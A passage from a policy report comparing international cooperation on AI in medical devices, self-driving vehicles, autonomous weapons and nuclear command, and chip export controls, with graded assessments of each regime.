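The mammogram company now wants to sell in both the United States and the EU, and it can do much of the work once. Both markets accept a quality management system based on the same international standard, ISO 13485, and the company can design its tests for both around the ten principles. It may also be able to reuse its clinical study. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft the forum released for comment in April, says results from one country can sometimes inform decisions in another if the patients, the disease and medical practice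 are similar enough.

Then the company has to apply twice, to the FDA in the United States and to a notified body in the EU, which is an organisation that a government has authorised to certify products. The FDA uses the forum's table of contents and the EU doesn't, so the company has to rearrange its file. The notified body may want more evidence about European patients, and the EU AI Act adds duties to those in device law. Neither organisation has to follow the other's decision, so the notified body could refuse to certify a product that Americans already use.

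Updates can make the two products more different. An FDA-approved change plan has no force in Europe, where the company has to determine separately whether the retrained program needs another assessment. A hospital in Boston might have the new version months before one in Lyon, and the company would have to support both versions and track faults in each.

Regulators are trying to reduce this duplication through "reliance", which means using another authority's assessment when making their own decision. Reliance is weaker than mutual recognition because the second regulator can still refuse. In February 2026 the forum published a playbook on reliance that leaves each regulator to decide how far to rely on others and endorses no single method (IMDRF, 2026). Speakers at a workshop the following month named legal limits as a barrier, according to IMDRF's *Outcome Statement 29th Session of the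 International Medical Device Regulators Forum* (2026). At the same session, the WHO presented its policy for listing regulators that meet its standards, a policy that now covers medical devices. A small country could use such a list to choose whose assessments to trust.

The most advanced example is the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which several regulators accept one audit of a manufacturer's quality system, although the audit does not approve the manufacturer's products. Britain is also reducing duplication by bringing its rules closer to Europe's. *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that the draft British regulations are meant to align with both EU law and the forum's work, and that the government expected to adopt them in December 2026. This alignment is mostly convergence, since Britain can do it alone.

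Full mutual recognition of devices is possible, but an unrelated dispute can end it. Switzerland and the EU accepted each other's device certificates until May 2021. Then talks on their wider relationship collapsed, and the EU declined to update the agreement for its new device law, although nobody had found a problem with Swiss devices. As a result, Swiss manufacturers had to meet the requirements for foreign suppliers.

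### Patient data and language models

Privacy law can make the shared principles harder to follow. A program needs data from patients like those it will serve, so a company selling worldwide would ideally combine records from many countries. The forum's April draft recommends using several sources, partly because this can reduce the need for extra studies in each new market, but it leaves privacy largely to national law. The EU allows patient records to leave only under certain conditions, and since 2025 the United States has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' health data to China. Two regulators can therefore agree on what data a company should use while their governments prevent the company from combining it. The American restrictions are based on national security, a concern that medical cooperation was supposed to avoid.

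The ten principles are harder to apply to general-purpose language models. One of them requires a company to keep its test cases separate from its training data. A company that builds a diagnostic assistant on someone else's model often can't check this, because it doesn't know what data the model's developer used for training. The developer may also change the model later without telling the company. A change control plan is of little use in that case, because it is designed for updates that the device company has planned.

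The forum acknowledges in its 2025 principles that device makers may not control the models they build on, and that the performance of generative AI is harder to measure. The April draft advises device makers to examine the supplier and the model's version history, document known limitations and watch for invented answers. It also says that general-purpose models typically lack training data representative of the intended patients. All this advice is for device makers, and medical rules have not yet spilled over into rules on the models themselves.

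Medical device rules do not cover some medical uses of AI. Whether software counts as a medical device usually depends on its maker's intended purpose. A company that sells a chatbot for general information may therefore need no device approval, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. The WHO's 2024 guidance on large models in healthcare covers a wider range of uses, but it is not legally binding.

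### Grade and conditions

This case gets grade 3 (common technical standards or test methods), with both the United States and China taking part. The ten principles alone would get only grade 2, because two regulators could follow all of them and still test a product quite differently. The shared definitions and fault codes raise the grade to 3. The case cannot get grade 4 while each authority requires its own approval. The self-reported adoption figures are weak evidence that any regulator has changed its behaviour.

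Low military value clearly helped cooperation, since poor testing of mammogram software gives no army an advantage. Companies also wanted common rules because they sell the same devices in many countries, and their trade associations have seats in the software working group. The freedom to opt out made joining easier, but it also kept the commitments limited.

The forum agreed on a definition of software as a medical device in 2013, eight years before the first AI principles. Governments therefore designed sector rules for medical AI for reasons other than expecting this agreement. Their device regulators already knew each other, which is an advantage of working through an established sector.

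A country may not need a sector-specific AI policy at home to benefit from this cooperation. The three regulators that wrote the original principles are from countries without a horizontal AI law, but the EU and South Korea both have one, and both reported implementing the principles within eight months of the forum's text. Their laws left the device regulators in place, and those regulators kept cooperating.

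## Self-driving vehicles

Vehicle regulators have cooperated for much longer than medical device regulators, and some of their agreements have legal force. They meet three times a year in Geneva at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) but open to any UN member. The forum oversees two agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998, and in June 2026 it adopted rules for self-driving vehicles under both.

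### The 1958 and 1998 agreements

Most parties to the 1958 agreement use type approval, in which a government authority examines a new model or part before the maker can sell it. The parties accept one another's approvals. If German officials approve a headlamp under a UN regulation, the maker can sell it in Japan without a second examination, provided Japan applies the same regulation. The agreement began in Europe and now has 62 parties, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), the EU has replaced more than 50 of its own directives with UN regulations.

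The 1998 agreement has no mutual recognition. Its parties, which include the United States, Canada and China, write global technical regulations together, and each government then decides how to put them into national law. The EU, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to both the 1958 and 1998 agreements. The European Commission explains that a qualified majority can adopt a regulation under the 1958 agreement, whereas the 1998 agreement requires consensus among the parties voting, so a single objection can block one.

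The United States stays out of the 1958 agreement mainly because of self-certification. An American carmaker declares that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no official has to approve a model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some vehicles afterwards and can order a recall if they fail. The country therefore has no approvals to offer its partners, and if it joined, it would have to accept foreign approvals in place of its own standards.

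Self-certification doesn't always keep a country out of the 1958 agreement, though. Australia belongs to it but issues no type approvals, as its delegate pointed out in a meeting record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a website that collects UN vehicle documents. But Australia no longer makes cars in large numbers, so it gives up little by accepting other countries' approvals. Self-certification also can't explain why China stays out, since China approves models before sale.

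### From traffic jams to driverless taxis

In June 2020 the parties to the 1958 agreement adopted UN Regulation 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. At first the regulation allowed a car to drive itself only at up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions. The driver had to take over when the system signalled, and if the driver did not, the car had to stop itself. Amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

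Regulators can test such a system fairly directly, because not much can happen on that kind of road. They can have another car cut in and check whether the system brakes in time. A driverless taxi in a city meets cyclists, roadworks and police officers waving it through a red light, and no list of tests could cover everything it might meet.

The 2026 rules therefore examine the company as well as the vehicle. A company that wants to sell a driverless taxi first needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, deciding when software is ready and handling faults throughout the vehicle's life. Auditors check these procedures. The company then tests the taxi in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and has to show that the tests are credible, for instance that the simulated brakes behave like the real ones. It puts the results into a safety case, a structured argument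 that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Once the taxis are in service, the company has to monitor and report on their performance, and each vehicle has to store safety data.

One part of the safety case might deal with a child running out from behind a parked bus. The company could support its argument with 10,000 simulated runs, 200 track runs with a dummy and a year of road records. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, notes that the rules don't prescribe a single performance threshold. Whoever assesses the taxi therefore has to judge how many simulated collisions are too many and whether the whole argument is convincing.

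This makes mutual recognition a bigger commitment than it is for headlamps. Two competent authorities could read the same safety case and disagree, yet a party that applies the regulation has to accept another party's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked at a meeting in January 2026 whether a provision on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to the country receiving an approved vehicle. The British delegate answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A country that has never assessed a driverless car would therefore rely on the skill of officials in the country that approved it.

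Software updates raise the same difficulty here as in medicine. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UN document on AI in vehicle safety, regulated systems don't keep learning on the road, so retrained software needs a new assessment before the company can send it to cars.

### Who adopted the 2026 rules

The forum adopted identical requirements in two votes on 24 June 2026, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in the first vote, which was unanimous, and their version is UN Regulation 185. In the second, 13 parties to the 1998 agreement voted in favour, including the United States, Canada and China. UNECE expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. The forum also passed 92 amendments to fit older regulations to automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights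 from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Some of these vehicles will have no steering wheel or pedals.

The United States and China both helped write the text. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says China led the drafting of the core contents and submitted dozens of technical proposals. Xinhua is a state news agency, so its claim that China led the drafting deserves some caution, but China is vice-chair of the working party that prepared the rules, and the working party's secretary also praised China's contribution. The American delegate told the January meeting that the United States was proud of the work. Neither government blocked the global regulation, though either could have because the 1998 agreement requires consensus.

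Parties to the 1998 agreement commit only to starting a national process for adopting all or part of the regulation and to giving written reasons if they refuse, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for public comment. NHTSA asked whether the draft conflicted with American safety standards and how it might affect innovation, so it had left itself room to adopt only parts of the text. Electric Autonomy's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Canada also voted in favour and still has to write domestic rules.

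On 30 July 2026, five weeks after the vote, China published a mandatory standard for automated driving that applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. Under the standard, for example, if the person in the driver's seat fails to take over, the car must try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic, and switch on its hazard lights. A Chinese delegate had told the January meeting that the national rules drew on the UN draft and added more detail.

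This is better evidence of changed behaviour than the self-reported adoption figures for medical devices, because carmakers can't sell new vehicle types in China without meeting the standard. It isn't conclusive, because China might have made its voluntary 2024 standard compulsory anyway. The new standard replaces that one, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*.

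### The American rule on connected vehicles

While NHTSA was negotiating with China over safety, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was closing the US market to Chinese vehicle technology. BIS, which also administers the controls on chip exports, issued its connected-vehicle rule on 14 January 2025. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* justifies the rule on the grounds that China or Russia could compel companies to hand over data from cars in the United States or to allow remote access to them.

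The rule covers the equipment that passenger vehicles use to communicate externally, such as cellular and Bluetooth modules, and the software that lets them drive themselves. The restrictions take effect in stages.

| From | What the rule prohibits |
|---|---|
| Model year 2027 | Importing or selling connected cars with covered software from suppliers tied to China or Russia |
| Model year 2027 | Sales of connected cars by manufacturers tied to China or Russia |
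| Model year 2030, or January 2029 for parts without a model year | Imports of communication hardware from suppliers tied to China or Russia |

Manufacturers under Chinese control face the strictest treatment. According to BIS (2025), they can't sell connected cars even if they build them in the United States, regardless of where the parts come from. Hogan Lovells' *US BIS final rule prohibits imports, sales of connected vehicles* adds that they can't run commercial services with self-driving cars either, so a Chinese robotaxi company can't keep its vehicles and sell rides instead. Cars already on the road are exempt.

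The software restrictions began to affect companies in 2026. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reported that in June Ford was seeking permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China. On 26 June, two days after the votes in Geneva, *Polestar banned from US market under rule targeting China-linked connected vehicles* (Revell, 2026) reported that Polestar, a Swedish brand under Chinese control, would have to stop American sales from model year 2027. BIS has also made exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations* describes three, covering such things as test vehicles, temporary imports and suppliers on a planned list of approved companies.

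Congress may go further. In early December 2026, the House and Senate sponsors of the Connected Vehicle Security Act agreed on a common text. It would ban the import, production, sale and resale of vehicles and connected technology tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and the first prohibitions would start in January 2027 (Vimal, 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*). The ban would last until at least 2042, and the Commerce Department could extend it five years at a time. Stumpf, in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*, expected a House vote in the week of 7 December that would require a two-thirds majority. A UN working group meets in The Hague that same week to continue work on automated driving. Its agenda, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, includes safety cases and reporting on vehicles in use.

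The sponsors have economic as well as security motives. In *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, chairman John Moolenaar calls Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices" and promises to protect American manufacturing from unfair trade. The sponsors also cite Europe as a warning. Stumpf notes that Chinese brands had 14.6 per cent of the European market in September. It is hard to tell how much of the bill would remain if security were the only concern. President Trump, who would have to sign it, has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in the United States.

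Better safety rules probably would not remove the security objection. A safety case deals with whether the car drives acceptably, and even a flawless one would leave open whether a government could later order the manufacturer to send a harmful update. The UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity relies on the manufacturer to keep intruders out, but American officials are worried about the manufacturer itself, or at least about the government that has power over it.

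### Chinese limits on vehicle data

China restricted vehicle data before the United States did. Under rules in force since October 2021, companies have to store "important" vehicle data inside China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. This includes data on traffic around military sites, video of a car's surroundings that shows faces or number plates, and personal information about more than 100,000 people. Earlier in 2021, some Chinese military sites had barred Tesla cars because of their cameras. Tesla set up a data centre in Shanghai to keep its Chinese data in the country.

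These limits matter for self-driving cars because developers train the software on road video. In January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that China wouldn't let the company send training video out of the country and that the US government wouldn't let it train the software in China. Together, the two governments' rules blocked the obvious ways to train an American system to drive on Chinese roads.

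The Chinese and American measures restrict different things. China's storage rule mostly concerns where data goes, and it applies to Chinese companies as well. A foreign carmaker can comply by building a local data centre, at some expense. The American rule concerns who controls the company, so a Chinese carmaker can do little to comply except sell itself or obtain an authorization. China's mapping rules are closer to the American approach, because they require foreign carmakers to work with a licensed Chinese partner when their cars collect detailed geographic data.

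*China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports that new cars in China with driver assistance will have to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. Regulators have good safety reasons to want this, and the UN rules also require recording and monitoring for automated systems. But the connection that lets a company fix a fault remotely also gives it the kind of access that BIS fears. The more safety rules depend on data from cars in use, the harder it may be to separate safety from security.

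### Grades for safety and security

UN Regulation 185 gets grade 4 (mutual recognition), with a note that it is binding. The grade is provisional until the regulation enters into force and authorities start accepting one another's approvals. The regulation doesn't get grade 5 because no international inspectors check the officials who oversee manufacturers. Neither the United States nor China takes part. Where an approved car may drive itself still depends on national traffic law.

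The global technical regulation gets grade 3 (common technical standards or test methods), and both the United States and China take part in it. The American connected-vehicle rule and the Chinese data limits get no grade, because each government imposed its measure alone. Mexico and Canada don't share the American position, since Chinese cars are popular in Mexico and have started to go on sale in Canada.

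The two UN votes show the trade-off between depth and participation. The technical requirements were the same in both versions, so bringing in the United States and China didn't weaken them, but the two countries joined only the version that lets each government approve cars as it likes. Both had stayed out of the 1958 agreement long before anyone proposed rules for driverless cars, so AI wasn't the reason they turned down mutual recognition.

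Scope can't explain why the same two governments cooperated on safety and put up barriers over security, because both sets of measures apply to a single sector and often to the same software. The vehicle case also casts doubt on the idea that practical cooperation builds trust for harder subjects. The United States put up its barrier during the years when American and Chinese officials were working together on automated driving and producing a common text. Any trust they built was among transport regulators, while the Commerce Department and Congress decided whether Chinese cars could enter the country.

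## Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Autonomous weapons are a test of whether a narrow scope is enough for international cooperation when the subject matters a great deal to armies. Governments have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 parties include the United States, China and Russia.

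The United States also had a narrow domestic policy before the talks began. In 2012 the Pentagon required autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

### How one state can stop the others

The convention sets general terms, and states add a protocol for each type of weapon. A protocol binds only the states that join it, but adopting one requires consensus among all parties to the convention. Any single country can therefore block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

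States can use this veto on procedure as well as substance. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, reported in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) that some states had prevented real debate at past meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. It seemed hard to find anyone willing to chair the 2026 review conference. UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, recorded that the 2025 annual meeting had a chair only on the understanding that it would last one day and skip the general debate.

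The consensus rule can't be the whole explanation for slow progress. The medical device forum and the 1998 vehicle agreement also work by consensus. Under the same rule, the CCW itself adopted a binding ban on lasers designed to blind people in 1995, before any army had used them, and the United States, Russia and China all joined that protocol. Armies gave up little, because few wanted the weapon and they could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. Relations between the great powers were also better in 1995, so the comparison isn't perfect.

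### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons moved slowly for a decade. A group of government experts took them over in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. The 2021 review conference continued the discussions but did not open treaty negotiations, as Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported. In 2023 the parties gave the experts the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

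The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it over three years, and the experts adopted the result by consensus on 4 September 2026. It gave the talks their first common description of the weapons. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference papers, a lethal autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and can kill. The description excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time.

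The description covers a drone that an officer releases over a valley to attack any tank it finds in the next hour, but not a drone sent to hit a particular tank at once, even if it steers itself. Under the agreed text, the army should keep the first drone under responsible human command, set appropriate limits on the area, time and kinds of target, and make it possible to switch the drone off where feasible. The army should also guard against biased data and against soldiers trusting the machine too readily, and responsibility stays with people.

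But "appropriate" gives the army a lot of discretion. One commander might think a valley of 5 square kilometres suitable, another might accept 500, and both could claim to follow the text. Even with a fixed limit, compliance would be hard to check. A software change could remove a drone's need for an operator's approval before each attack, and an inspector looking at the aircraft couldn't see the difference.

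The September text also lost much of its content as delegations negotiated a consensus. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Brazil's delegate complained that references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version, had all disappeared (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, automatic transcript). Austria's delegate blamed a few delegations for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", though it noted record support for negotiating binding rules.

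### The decision of 21 November 2026

By then most governments wanted to move on to a treaty. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which needs only a majority to act, voted on 29 October to urge CCW parties to start negotiating. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

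Support for a binding treaty was smaller than that vote suggests. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 130 supporters worldwide. At the review conference in Geneva, the coalition recorded 98 states that either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Only a little over 70 had said the experts' text was a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Voting for a resolution commits a government to almost nothing, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide.

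The conference opened on 16 November with several rival plans. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft treaty within a year. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on the subject, had proposed a slower version (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted a five-year process and no treaty.

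| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument with its legal force left open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

On 21 November, the parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The experts first meet in March 2027 and will recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol. They also work by consensus, so any state can block that recommendation.

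The decision goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts must now write the instrument, not just list its elements. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called it a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour is unpredictable. An unnamed diplomat quoted in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right.

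### The American, Russian and Chinese positions

In a paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that states could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and could start following it at once, without waiting for ratification. It also thought that careful use of autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The points about speed are reasonable, but they don't explain why the American plan would have taken longer than either treaty plan.

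Russia agrees that humans should control these weapons, but would let each state decide the form of control. Its delegate told the September meeting that existing humanitarian law already applies in full and that there was no convincing case for preventive restrictions. The delegate also called the CCW the best forum and said discussion elsewhere was "counterproductive". Many states that want a treaty also prefer the CCW because the major military powers belong to it, but Russia has the added advantage of a veto there.

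China said little in September beyond welcoming the report and hoping for a mandate acceptable to all. In 2018 it had supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once launched and that could learn beyond what their makers expected. Hardly any weapon an army would want to buy fits that definition, so a government could support the ban without giving up much.

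The opponents could have let others write a treaty and then stayed out, as the United States and China did with mutual recognition of vehicles. They may have feared that a treaty would affect them even if they didn't join. A widely accepted ban can make a weapon disreputable, and India's delegate warned in September against stigmatising emerging technologies. Allies that had joined might also hesitate to fight beside an army that used the banned weapons. The freedom to opt out helped medical regulators and carmaking countries to agree, but it was not enough to produce agreement on autonomous weapons.

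Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate without the opponents. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, after the CCW had failed to ban them, and more than 160 states joined the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines look useful again, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw. Singapore's delegate said in September that a treaty without the states most capable of building autonomous weapons would hardly be effective. Such a treaty might still restrain its members, and perhaps the market for these weapons.

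### Declarations for the willing

Two softer routes avoid the veto because they rely on voluntary endorsements. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and that November it published a revised text with other governments. The declaration covers all military AI, including logistics software. States that endorse it say they will review new weapons for legality, test systems, train the people who use them, and be able to shut down a system that does not behave as intended. Much of this resembles existing Pentagon requirements. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China, Russia and India had not.

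The second route is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each has ended with a text for governments to endorse.

| REAIM summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

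The first text was a general call to use military AI responsibly. The Seoul text was more specific, with passages on risk assessment and human control, and China declined to endorse it, which fits the trade-off between depth and participation. The fall to 35 endorsements in Spain is harder to interpret, because the American government had changed in the meantime and its relations with allies were strained. The Dutch defence minister attributed the fall to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their rivals don't. Most of the 85 governments at the Spanish summit did not endorse its text, even though none of these texts is binding.

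### One sentence about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement, a single sentence, is the narrowest in the field. The presidents did not sign a joint document, but the accounts their governments published separately matched on this point.

The two presidents were able to promise human control over the use of nuclear weapons partly because they gave up nothing they valued. Neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and neither had announced any plan to let one decide. Each country would also suffer from a mistake by the other. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, and American officials had publicly asked China and Russia to do the same.

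Agreement on human control of nuclear weapons still took time. The first version of the American political declaration, in February 2023, had a clause on it, but the November 2023 version did not. China declined the Seoul text, which had a similar clause, only two months before the Lima meeting. Perhaps Xi preferred a statement between equals to a document that American allies had drafted. The Seoul clause also went further, calling for human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, while the Lima sentence mentions only the decision.

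An early-warning program might report, with 95 per cent confidence, that 200 missiles are on their way, leaving a president ten minutes to respond. If the president then ordered a strike, both governments could say that they had kept their word because a human made the decision, even though the program had largely determined it. The Lima sentence does not define control in a way that would settle such a case. It also does not limit AI in early warning, in target selection or in the conventional weapons that might threaten a nuclear force.

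It also has no verification mechanism, and one is hard to imagine. Inspectors would need access to the systems that states guard most closely, and a government could install different software after the inspectors left. Russia, which has the largest stock of warheads, took no part.

The current status of the Lima commitment is uncertain. Biden left office two months after the meeting. In December 2024, Congress wrote into law a related policy that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. When President Trump met Xi in Busan in October 2025, the published accounts focused on trade and did not repeat the commitment. The protocol on frontier models that Bessent described in May 2026 has a different purpose.

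### Grades for the military cases

The CCW talks, which include both the United States and China, get grade 2 (common principles). The November decision alone would get grade 1, since it mainly schedules more meetings, but the September text adds a shared description of the weapons and some agreed aims. The talks don't reach grade 3 because armies have no common way to test or measure anything. The political declaration also gets grade 2, with the United States but without China. REAIM gets grade 2 too, though by 2026 it no longer included either country. The nuclear statement barely gets grade 2, because it probably didn't change what either government was doing.

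These grades are lower than those for medical devices and vehicles, which counts against the claim that narrow scope is enough. Turobov and colleagues can fairly reply that they never proposed starting with weapons, but in that case the low stakes of their chosen fields may matter more than whether the rules are sector-specific.

The value of the particular option a state gives up may predict agreement better than a weapon's overall military value. Nuclear weapons have the most military value of anything discussed here, yet the two rivals agreed on a sentence about them, because their leaders lost nothing by keeping the nuclear decision for themselves. Armies also lost little when they gave up blinding lasers, but an army that accepted strict limits on autonomous drones might lose a battle.

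This argument becomes circular if the only evidence that an option had little value is that states gave it up. The American record gives some independent evidence. The Pentagon required human judgment over autonomous weapons eleven years before Washington asked other countries to endorse similar principles, and the United States had promised human control of nuclear decisions two years before Lima. In both cases it asked others to accept a limit it had already chosen for itself.

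## Chip export controls and Pax Silica

In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, mainly because it expected the Chinese armed forces to benefit from them. Unlike the medical and vehicle agreements, which help products cross borders, these controls block exports, and the United States has needed other governments to help.

### How the controls work

BIS, the bureau behind the connected-vehicle rule, uses a score called total processing performance to decide which chips are advanced. The score is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 chip does 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992, which is above the 2022 limit of 4,800.

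At first, the controls covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore slowed the A100's connection to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, which stopped buyers from combining many weaker chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose performance score was just under one of the new limits, 2,400.

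| Nvidia chip | Score | Limits of October 2022 | Limits of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | Not covered | Not covered |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Covered | Covered |

A company needs a licence to export a covered chip to China. BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions, and for the best chips it normally refuses.

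The controls also cover goods made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS treats certain goods made with American technology as subject to American law. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses American machines and software, so a Chinese company can't avoid the controls by designing its own advanced chip and ordering it from TSMC. The United States had already used a version of this rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020.

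### From three tiers to remote access

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have extended the controls to most of the world. It had three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies could buy chips with few restrictions.
- About 120 other countries faced national caps, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The basic cap through 2027 was a combined score of 790 million, or roughly 50,000 chips of the H200's class.
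- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing.

The rule put ten EU members in the first tier and the other seventeen in the second, although all of them belong to a single market. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It objected to the paperwork and to the diplomatic damage of telling dozens of friendly countries that they were second-tier.

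US policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the government required a licence even for the H20, then said in July that it would grant those licences. In January 2026 BIS began considering H200 sales case by case. A seller has to show, among other things, that the buyer won't put the chips to military use and that shipments to China stay below half the volume shipped to American customers. The H200's performance score is almost seven times the H20's. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained above the limit for case-by-case review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

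The government tightened the rules on renting chips while it loosened those on selling them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains that Chinese companies that couldn't buy restricted chips could still rent time on them in other countries. BIS announced a rule restricting this on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large blocks of them abroad. Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get one or cut off access. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries.

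The slightly odd result is that a Chinese company might now get permission to install H200s in Shanghai but be refused permission to rent similar chips overseas, where an American ally could at least monitor the data center.

### Why Washington needed the Dutch and the Japanese

Chip controls would achieve little in the long run if China could make equally good chips, so the United States also restricts exports of the machines that make them. But it has no monopoly on these machines. If BIS stops an American company from selling an etching machine to a factory in Shanghai, Tokyo Electron, a Japanese competitor, could sell the factory a similar one. The restriction would then delay China by a few months, and the American company would lose the order.

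Lithography matters even more, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to export one to China, partly because of American pressure that began in 2018. But factories can make fairly advanced chips with deep ultraviolet machines, an older type, by printing each layer several times. ASML sold many of these to China, and Japan's Nikon makes them too.

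The usual forum for aligning export controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees on lists of sensitive goods by consensus. Russia is a member, so new controls on advanced technology had little chance there after its invasion of Ukraine. The United States instead negotiated directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments, and the three reached an understanding in January 2023, which they did not publish.

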